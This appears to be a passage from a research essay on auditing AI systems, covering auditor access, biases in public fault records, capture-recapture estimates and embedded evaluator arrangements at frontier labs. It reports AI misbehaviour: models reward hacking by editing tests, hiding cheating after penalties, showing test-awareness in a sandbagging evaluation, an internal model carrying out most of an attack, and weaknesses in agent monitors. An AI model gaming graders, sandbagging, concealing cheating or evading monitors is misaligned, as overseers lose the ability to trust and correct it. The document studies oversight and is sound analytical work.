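Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied how much of a model auditors could see, how many queries they could make and how much computing power they had. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to answer one question about another model. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answers. Higher levels added the model's numerical confidence and then its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest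 the output.

In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If f(x) is the prediction for a person x, and A is that person's group, the gap is

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|.

All of this concerns the model's output, so an auditor mainly needs enough queries to estimate two averages. If an auditor splits n queries equally between the groups and about half the answers in each are "yes", the estimated difference will typically be off by about 1/√n, which is 0.5 with four queries and 0.1 with a hundred. In the experiment, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

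Access mattered more in the second task, which was to detect a developer who falsifies answers. For some queries, the developer returned the model's output for a different, plausible-looking input that reversed the answer. A probe given only the answers had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. With full access, the average AUC rose to about 0.69. Part of the improvement came from the layer nearest the input, probably because it holds information about the input that later layers have lost. More queries helped only when the probe had access to more than the answers, and mostly stopped helping after about a hundred per model.

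The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data could almost make up for missing access. With 3,000 examples and no hidden layers, the AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.92 for 100 examples and one hidden layer. With both the larger data set and the hidden layer, the AUC was 0.98.

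Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another. For example, a company that won't reveal a model's internals might offer more queries instead. That would be a fair trade in an audit of the fairness gap, but a poor one if the company might falsify its answers. An auditor can't always tell in advance which situation applies.

### Noticing a fault and confirming it

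AuditBench seems to suggest that auditors don't need access to a model's internals, while two of the three tasks above suggest that they do. The main difference is what the auditor already knew. The probes were trained to answer one question, using examples labeled with the correct answers, so they could pick out the internal patterns that went with a lie. The AuditBench investigator had no specific question or labeled examples, only a list of internal patterns, and had to guess which ones mattered. Internal access may therefore be more useful for confirming a suspicion than for forming one.

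The faults also differed in how visible they were from outside. Every AuditBench model displayed its behavior in some conversations, so an investigator with enough varied prompts might see it. The falsified answers were designed to look plausible, so a probe limited to them would have yielded little evidence of the fault, however many it collected. Where a fault does show in the output, the two studies' results largely agree. The helper model in AuditBench supplied more queries and computing power, the same resources that improved the fairness estimates.

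Another shared finding is that methods based on a model's internals can fail on unfamiliar cases. With all available data and full access, the lie-detecting probes had an average AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds. More access made them worse on one of the other kinds, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

An earlier exercise is better evidence for the value of deep access. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Only one team lacked that access, so it may just have been less skilled or less lucky. But when Anthropic gave its investigator agent the same task, searching the training data and examining the model's internals were both essential to success. AuditBench did not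 give its investigator the training data, which Goyal and colleagues leave for future work.

Records of how the developer scored the training data may matter just as much for finding misspecified objectives, and they did in the goblin case. Neither AuditBench nor Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's independent evidence about the target, such as the medical records that exposed the fault in the hospital algorithm.

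### Planted faults and real ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model narrowly on one behavior changes a small, recognizable part of it, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Most of the models that Goyal and colleagues audited were tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the lies used to train their probes came from models instructed to deceive.

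Most of the auditors in these experiments were software, so the results are a doubtful guide to what people could do. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might use its tools better, which could narrow the gap between finding evidence and using it. An expert might also learn more from a model's hidden layers than a small probe does. But Goyal and colleagues based many of their comparisons on the best of 64 runs, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best.

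None of these experiments compared insiders with outsiders on the same fault. To do that, researchers could plant a faulty reward in a model's training and ask the team that designed the training and a group of outsiders to look for it, with equal time and tools. If some outsiders received the team's design documents and some insiders received only the finished model, the results would help separate the effect of access from that of shared assumptions. Reproducing the incentives inside a company would be harder.

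## Whether outsiders really find more, and how the public record misleads

The public record includes only the misspecified objectives that someone disclosed, so it can't show how often developers find one and fix it without telling anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that developers train their systems on 200 misspecified objectives. Insiders catch 160 of them and publish 8. Outsiders find 12 of the remaining 40 and publish them all. Outsiders then account for 60% of the 20 public cases but only 7% of all 172 discoveries.

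The table below changes only the number of cases that insiders publish.

| Cases insiders publish, out of 160 | Public cases | Outsiders' share of public cases | Insiders' share of all discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 86% | 93% |
| 8 | 20 | 60% | 93% |
| 40 | 52 | 23% | 93% |
| 160 | 172 | 7% | 93% |

The same public record can also come from developers who catch far fewer faults. If insiders catch only 10 of the 200 faults and publish 8, while outsiders still find 12, the outsiders' share of the public cases is still 60%. But outsiders have now made most of the discoveries (12 of 22), and 178 faults remain unfound instead of 28.

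Let s be the outsiders' share of public cases and q the fraction of their discoveries that insiders publish. If outsiders publish everything they find, the number of insider discoveries for each outsider discovery is

(1 − s) / (s × q).

When s is 60%, this is 0.67/q, so insiders have found more than outsiders unless they publish over two-thirds of what they find. Few companies probably publish close to that much, since they don't typically disclose their internal audits. Amazon published nothing about its hiring model. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments in a single review but disclosed this only months later.

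The 12 outside discoveries still matter. If insiders caught their 160 faults before release, outsiders made every discovery in systems already in use. They also found 12 of the 40 faults that the developers had missed, or 30%. That percentage is the most useful figure for deciding whether outside evaluation is worthwhile, but nobody can calculate it without knowing that 28 faults went unfound.

Outsiders don't publish everything either. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It found that organizations receiving a report do not share it with others by default, so a user's discovery can stay private. If outsiders published only half of what they found, their 12 public cases would represent 24 discoveries, and the insiders' share would fall from 93% to 87%.

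### What AI incident databases count

Public databases of AI incidents mostly record news coverage, which makes them a poor source of numbers on who finds faults. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed the 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, which editors and volunteers compile from media reports. The database has fields for the developer, the deployer and the people harmed, but none for whoever first noticed the fault. Its editors began recording official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and only 5.8% of new incidents since then have one.

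A few people also have a lot of influence over what the database includes, since seven submitters supplied more than 70% of its incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The other large hand-built collection, the AIAAIC Repository, doesn't record who submitted each incident.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents from AIAAIC, comes closest to a count by discoverer. Two researchers read the reports and coded each incident's "disclosure source", meaning whoever first revealed it to the public. An incident could have more than one source. Victims and other members of the public were a source for 38% of the incidents, and journalists, authorities and researchers for 53%. Developers and the organizations using their systems revealed few of the incidents.

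These figures show who published a problem, which is weak evidence of who noticed it first. An engineer who found a fault a year before a newspaper did would not be counted. The researchers acknowledge that problems known only inside companies are missing or underrepresented. Most of the incidents also had nothing to do with a misspecified objective. The most common type was fake or non-consensual content, such as deepfakes, and the researchers traced only 25 of the 202 incidents to the AI technology itself.

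In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and compared 1,901 of them with the filings that companies must make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported only 33 of those 1,901, or 1.7%.

Using 1.7% as the value of q would be a mistake. The databases depend on media coverage, so the 1,901 incidents omit nearly everything that companies found and fixed quietly. The study also left out blog posts, technical reports, and companies that did not file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which has published more about its own faults than most companies have.

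The study's more useful finding is that disclosure depends on the kind of harm. Companies' filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. In one case of harm to society, a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose the risks that could cost them money. If companies treat the faults they find the same way, outsiders will seem especially good at finding harms to society, partly because companies rarely mention the ones they find.

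No sound count of AI faults by discoverer seems to exist. Reviews of algorithm audits don't provide one, because they can only include published audits. The eight language model cases discussed earlier don't provide one either. Developers' staff helped notice seven of them, but most of the cases are well documented only because a developer wrote about them.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Researchers have done better at tracing who exposes corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who started the exposure, which was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited a regional edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually named.

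| Who exposed the fraud | Cases |
|---|---|
| Management or the board | 64 |
| Other employees | 26 |
| Short sellers (investors who bet on a falling share price) | 22 |
| Financial analysts | 21 |
| Media | 20 |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 |
| Outside auditors | 16 |
| SEC | 10 |
| Customers, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 |

The researchers classed every row except the first as external, which gives outsiders 152 of the 216 cases, or 70%. But those include 26 cases exposed by employees, among them at least one chief executive who forced his company to reveal its problems. Counting all employees as insiders lowers the outsiders' share to 58%. The researchers admit that some journalists may also have had secret tips from employees. In the extreme case where employees were behind all 20 media stories, the outsiders' share would fall to 49%.

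Short sellers also complicated the coding, because they have reasons to hide their role. The researchers reassigned a case to short sellers if bets against the company had been unusually high just before the fraud came out. This moved ten cases from management or the board to outsiders. A reasonable person could have made each of these choices differently, and together they determine whether the share of frauds credited to outsiders is about half or more than two-thirds.

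Dyck and colleagues also warn that their sample omits frauds that companies caught too early to become public. They call their figure for internal detection "undoubtedly a vast under-estimate" and leave internally detected cases out of most of their analysis. Their sample therefore has the same bias as the public record of AI faults.

The study shows more clearly that rewards and penalties affect who comes forward. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers, and such fraud is common in health care. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 externally revealed frauds in that industry (41%), compared with 19 of 135 elsewhere (14%). Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said that they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

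Outside auditors exposed 6% of the externally revealed frauds before a 2002 law tightened the rules on auditing, and 24% afterward, though the second figure is based on only 38 cases. The law also made auditors examine companies' internal controls more closely, so they may have noticed more fraud as well as reported more of it. Still, the change shows that a group's share of public discoveries can rise quickly when its duties and incentives change.

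### When the company is the victim

Insiders do better at detecting a different kind of fraud, occupational fraud, which staff commit against their own employers. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Of these, 43% were detected through tips, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Employees' tips therefore exposed more than a fifth of the cases.

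Internal audit was the next most common method of detection. According to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*, tips were almost three times as likely as internal audits to uncover a fraud, which implies that internal audits caught roughly 15% of frauds. External audits caught fewer.

The difference probably arises partly because a company losing money to a dishonest employee wants the fraud found, whereas managers who are misleading investors don't. Misspecified objectives can resemble either kind of fraud. Facebook responded within months when its ranking formula drove away users in India, but took years to deal with the angry-face reaction. The samples also differ. Certified Fraud Examiners investigated all of the ACFE's cases, and a company that has called in an investigator already suspects something.

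An employee's discovery of a bad proxy can be counted as an insider's or an outsider's, depending on who acts on it. If a data scientist reports the proxy to a manager, who fixes it, the public never hears of it. If the manager does nothing and the data scientist calls a reporter, the newspaper gets the credit, even though an insider found the fault. A tally of public cases can therefore make outsiders seem more perceptive than developers when the difference is in how managers respond to their staff.

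### Estimating how much goes undetected

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 gave researchers a rare chance to estimate how many frauds go undetected. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and regulators, investors and journalists examined them more closely than other companies. According to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, this scrutiny uncovered three times as much fraud as was detected at other companies.

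If 10% of the companies in each group were committing fraud, and the scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients, the rate of detected fraud elsewhere would be about 3.3%, a third of the true rate. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the normal detection rate would be even lower. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) concluded that only about one-third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more likely than other companies to commit fraud.

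Something similar happened at Anthropic on a small scale, when the Hugging Face breach led it to search its records and find incidents it had missed. But nobody has compared AI companies that suddenly came under scrutiny with companies that didn't.

### Accurate scores on the wrong measure

Companies could also mislead the public by misreporting their results, which would give outsiders easy discoveries. Epoch AI checked for this in scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. It compared developers' published scores with its own measurements for eight leading models, one from each developer, released between 2023 and 2025. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest gap was 2.8 percentage points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

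The test could not have detected slight exaggeration, because Epoch AI's scores had a standard error of two to three points. Seven of the eight scores came from the developers, and six of those were higher than Epoch AI's, although that could be chance. GPQA Diamond is also easy for outsiders to run, so a company that inflated its score would risk being caught. Companies may be less careful with results that nobody else can check.

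Even so, the comparison suggests that misreporting a score and choosing the wrong measure are separate problems. Checking developers' published scores is useful, but it would seldom expose a misspecified objective like the hospital algorithm's.

### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many faults remain unfound without waiting for a scandal. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. It also works with two teams looking for faults.

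Suppose insiders find 30 faults, outsiders find 20, and 12 faults are on both lists. Insiders found 12 of the outsiders' 20, or 60%. If they found 60% of all faults too, their 30 implies a total of 50. In general, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each team found and m is the overlap. The two teams have found 38 different faults between them (30 + 20 − 12), so an estimated 12 remain.

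The method assumes that the teams search independently. That may be reasonable for two factory inspectors who check the same items separately, as in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), but AI developers and outside evaluators often use the same tests. If there are 50 faults and shared methods raise the number found by both teams from 12 to 18, the estimate drops to 33. The teams would have found 32 faults between them and would think only one was left, when 18 remained.

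Shared methods also make the second search less valuable. Ghanem et al. (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, express a second reviewer's chance of catching a fault that the first one missed as

1 − Pr(both miss) / p,

where p is the chance that the first reviewer misses it. In the original example, insiders miss 20 of the 50 faults and both teams miss 12, so outsiders catch 40% of what the insiders missed. With shared methods, both teams miss 18, and outsiders catch only 10%. This is a result of the model's arithmetic, and nobody has measured these rates for real AI audits.

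Unequal difficulty causes an error in the same direction, even when the teams work independently. Suppose there are 24 easy faults and 40 hard ones. Insiders find 20 of the easy faults and 10 of the hard ones, while outsiders find 12 and 8. The expected overlap is 20 × 12 / 24 = 10 easy faults and 10 × 8 / 40 = 2 hard ones. These are the same totals as before (30, 20 and 12), so the estimate is again 50, but the true number is 64. Most of the overlap is easy faults, which makes each search look more thorough than it was.

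The estimate can also be too high. If insiders mostly find errors in training code while outsiders mostly find harms to users, their lists will overlap less than chance would predict. An overlap of 6 instead of 12 would double the estimate to 100. The overlap also shrinks if outsiders skip faults they know the developer has already found.

Very small overlaps also cause problems because the formula divides by m, so it gives no answer when m is zero. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies a standard correction, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, to a case where one reviewer found 12 defects and the other found none. The corrected estimate is 12, which implies that no defects remain. But this is weak evidence, because a reviewer who finds nothing provides almost no information about what remains.

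Nobody could apply the method to the existing public record of AI faults. Developers would have to share the faults they kept private, and both teams would have to search the same version of a system before any faults were fixed. In the example of the 200 objectives, the overlap is zero because outsiders see only the objectives that insiders had not removed. Someone would also have to decide when two reports describe the same fault. This is harder when reporting systems ask for different information, as Longpre and colleagues found they do.

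A single team can also use the failures it has already seen to estimate its chance of meeting new ones. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a method for this, but notes that an imperfect check may miss failures or mistake successes for failures. Capture-recapture has the same weakness, because it can't count faults that neither team would recognize.

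## How outside evaluation of frontier models works and what follows from it

Outside evaluators can find a faulty objective only with enough access to the model. As of December 2026, they have three main kinds of access to frontier models.

Outsiders evaluate frontier models in three ways. Most users and academics rely on public access, which lets anyone question a released model and read what its developer publishes about it. In pre-release testing, a developer lets selected groups try a model before the public gets it. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4, and outside groups tested GPT-5's ability to deceive people, work alone for long periods, help plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. The third way is embedded evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that embedded evaluators should see as much as a developer's senior alignment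 researchers, or the employees who do similar risk assessments. Most arrangements so far have given evaluators less access than that.

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards and found that 68% were internal. According to Charnock and colleagues, most outside evaluators never see the internal systems around a model.

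Some pre-release testers also see the model's private reasoning, which can change their conclusions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately score badly if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. This makes its correct answers weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a test, and an evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed those signs.

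### Why a finished model can hide a bad objective

An evaluator who tests a finished model can observe its behavior but can't see what training rewarded. Suppose a developer trains a model on coding tasks, 2% of which let the model edit the tests that check its work, and the model learns to edit them whenever it can. An outside evaluator then gives the finished model 500 tasks with locked test files and finds nothing wrong. Running 5,000 locked tasks would not reveal the flaw either. Even if one task in a thousand left its test files open, a random sample of 500 would have a 61% chance of including none of them. Someone who could read the training tasks and their graders might find the flaw in an afternoon.

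Later training can also hide the effects of earlier training. When OpenAI penalized models for planning to cheat, some kept cheating without mentioning it. The model that causes trouble may also not be the one that outsiders test. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, dated July 9, 2026. The attack on Hugging Face peaked a few days later, but an internal research model carried out most of it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the sequence of events supports the argument.

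Four kinds of material would help to expose a misspecified objective.

| Material | What an evaluator could learn from it | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward definitions and weights | Whether a signal is a poor proxy for the target, or counts for too much | User ratings in GPT-4o's reward |
| Graders | Whether bad answers can score well, or good ones fail | Anthropic's reward for honesty, which excessive disclaimers could satisfy |
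| Training transcripts with their scores | What the model actually did to earn a high score | The OpenAI agent that earned a reward by copying an answer |
| Intermediate versions of the model | When a behavior began, and so which change might have caused it | o3's growing preference for what the grader wanted |

The transcripts are especially useful because a model that has found a way to cheat should cheat more often in its highest-scoring attempts. An evaluator can read those first instead of hoping to provoke the cheating.

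Even all four may not be enough, because a grader can work as intended and still measure the wrong thing. An evaluator would then need separate evidence about the target, as in the hospital study. For a chatbot, this could be a study of how its users fare over several months.

### What developers have agreed to so far

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Evaluators and time | What they could see | Main limits |
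|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor internal agents | Narrow subject |
| Frontier Risk Report, February–March 2026 | METR, four companies | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and private information about their use | Companies approved the release of non-public information |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Three people, six days | Records of the agents' behavior | Seven agreed questions, no queries to the main model, company redaction |
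| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and records of changes to training | Limits on reporting what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | No published length | Versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | No published results on internal-only models |
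| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | No published length | Models' internal activity | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The pilot at Anthropic was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, according to Charnock and colleagues. A METR employee spent only three weeks trying to defeat some of the monitors that watch Anthropic's AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. This is good evidence that an outsider with access can find things insiders have missed, but the pilot tested the monitors and not the training rewards.

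METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was broader. It drew on METR's own tests and on what the companies told it about their models' abilities, their internal use of AI and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report. It designed the exercise to assess companies rather than particular models and plans to repeat it periodically, so a company can't avoid scrutiny by keeping a model internal. But an evaluator who relies partly on what a company chooses to describe will have trouble finding faults the company hasn't thought about.

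METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three people who examined the Hugging Face breach, two from METR and a contractor for Redwood Research. Goyal and colleagues point out that this was the only external investigation and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Agreeing on seven questions in advance is a reasonable way to find out what happened in a known incident but a poor way to discover a fault that nobody has asked about.

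### OpenAI's November agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

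OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. The company says assessors will get some of the same resources as its researchers, "based on what each evaluation needs" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). It lists intermediate versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff. Reward definitions and graders would normally be in the source code, so the full list could cover most of what an evaluator needs to find a misspecified objective, but each assessor gets only part of it.

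Apollo's assessment addresses the problem most directly. The first of the four claims it will assess is that OpenAI's training did not encourage subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer's intentions. For this, Apollo will get selected training data, test results, records of interventions in training, and access to researchers who can explain them. Assessing this claim would not cover a reward that made a model flatter its users or pad its answers without any subversion.

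METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and change them as it learns more. This freedom makes METR's assessment the most likely of the four to find a fault nobody suspected, though only in the run that OpenAI agreed to let it examine.

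Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests rather than its training. It wants to know how well the company's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which bears directly on whether developers miss faults because of their methods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail:

- OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and office space, but does not pay Transluce or its staff.
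- OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will give a complete version of its findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

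Transluce says this is "not comparable" to an employee's access. It expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details are not settled.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they run, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. Its work may well be useful, but it is not the same kind of check as METR's.

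Critics compared the program with Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. OpenAI started the program voluntarily, but it is less than Altman offered.

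### Talking to the staff

Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Access to them matters more for misspecified objectives than for many other faults. Anyone who tests a monitor can find its weaknesses, but the reason a team chose one reward over another may exist only in people's memories and messages.

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. These restrictions protect OpenAI from rumors and careless remarks, but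 they also mean that an employee with an embarrassing story must expect the company to hear about it.

A dispute in October made that prospect more worrying. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

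OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which the company called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the researchers had shared.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company needs rules about what its staff can send to other organizations, and people who break them may believe they are acting for safety. But even if OpenAI was entirely justified, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because they can't tell exactly what was allowed. The three researchers said that the company's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement. A written rule about what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both sides better than judging a disclosure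 afterward.

### What companies do with outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler, November 2026) is the largest study so far of how developers respond to outside evaluators. It covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings and classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own published safety frameworks.

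Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

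The headline figure is easy to misread as the share of problems that companies ignored. A company that quietly fixed a fault would count as not responding, and so would one that announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. If u is the fraction of the 154 findings that companies dealt with in either of these ways, the share they really left alone is

154 × (1 − u) / 179.

The share of faults that companies neglected is 86% if they made no unannounced fixes, 43% if they fixed half of the faults that had no documented response, and 17% if they fixed four-fifths. The study can't show which figure is closest. Companies often fix faults without saying so, as Anthropic's and Amazon's cases show, so 86% is probably too high, but some of the 25 documented responses may not have worked.

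The sample also leaves out findings that evaluators never published. Under Transluce's agreement, for example, Transluce could find a fault in an internal model and OpenAI could fix it, and neither the finding nor the fix would appear in this count. Companies might respond to private findings faster, because they can act without embarrassment, or more slowly, because nobody outside is watching.

The study does establish that outsiders usually can't check whether a company has acted. Without that information, an evaluator can't decide whether to test for a fault again, and a customer can't tell whether a two-year-old warning still applies.

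### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues list ways in which people have used even ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data, or train a cheaper imitation. Deeper access increases these risks, and the materials that would best expose a misspecified objective may be the most sensitive. An evaluator who could never memorize a model's weights could easily remember how a clever grader works and describe it to a rival months later.

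Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded evaluators pose a greater risk to intellectual property than remote ones, partly because they will come across secrets by accident. Companies can supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they take off the premises, and bar them from joining a competitor for a period afterward. Embedding may be safer for other security risks, because a company can show an evaluator a sensitive system on an office computer without sending anything out of the building.

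Outside evaluation also carries legal risks. A developer may worry that evaluators will find misconduct unrelated to their task, or that a court will later order the evaluators to hand over their notes. Evaluations also take up the time of the engineers who best understand the system. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would reduce the time needed but not eliminate it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, supports outside assessment "where appropriate" as a supplement to developers' own work, which leaves the developer to decide when it is appropriate.

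Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret. A developer that sees a test in advance can train a model to pass it, deliberately or by accident, and the test then becomes another bad proxy. *Position* (2025) therefore argues that effective evaluation of proprietary systems requires privacy for both developers and evaluators.

Trade secrecy is a much stronger argument against publishing details than against showing them to evaluators. For example, METR saw internal evidence for its November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusion, which is better than taking Anthropic's only as long as METR is independent.

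### The risk of capture

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) doubt that such independence will last. Developers largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what becomes public, so evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Kalkar and colleagues see embedding as an early sign of capture, in which evaluators come to serve the companies they are supposed to check.

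The evidence for this is mixed. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the same few outside evaluators appear across many developers' system cards, that some receive money from developers they help evaluate, and that a small group of donors, companies and governments provides much of the funding. These findings show that the field depends on few sources, but they don't show that anyone has softened a report, and METR has published findings that embarrassed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, readers might not be able to tell if a report had been softened, just as readers of the dependent auditors' reports in Gujarat could not tell how many readings were false.

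An embedded evaluator may also lose the advantage of not sharing the team's assumptions. After a year in a company's offices, an evaluator may find its choice of reward as natural as its engineers do. Nobody has measured this in AI, but the possibility is a reason to also use evaluators who have never worked inside the company. Both Transluce and the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, say that embedding should not replace wider public scrutiny.

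A more basic objection is that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. An AI company can usually go ahead unless someone shows that its model is dangerous, whereas a drug company has to show that its product is safe. Better evaluators would find more faults under either rule, but they would not change which party has the burden of proof.

### Matching remedies to causes

The right remedy depends on why outsiders find so many harmful proxies, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another.

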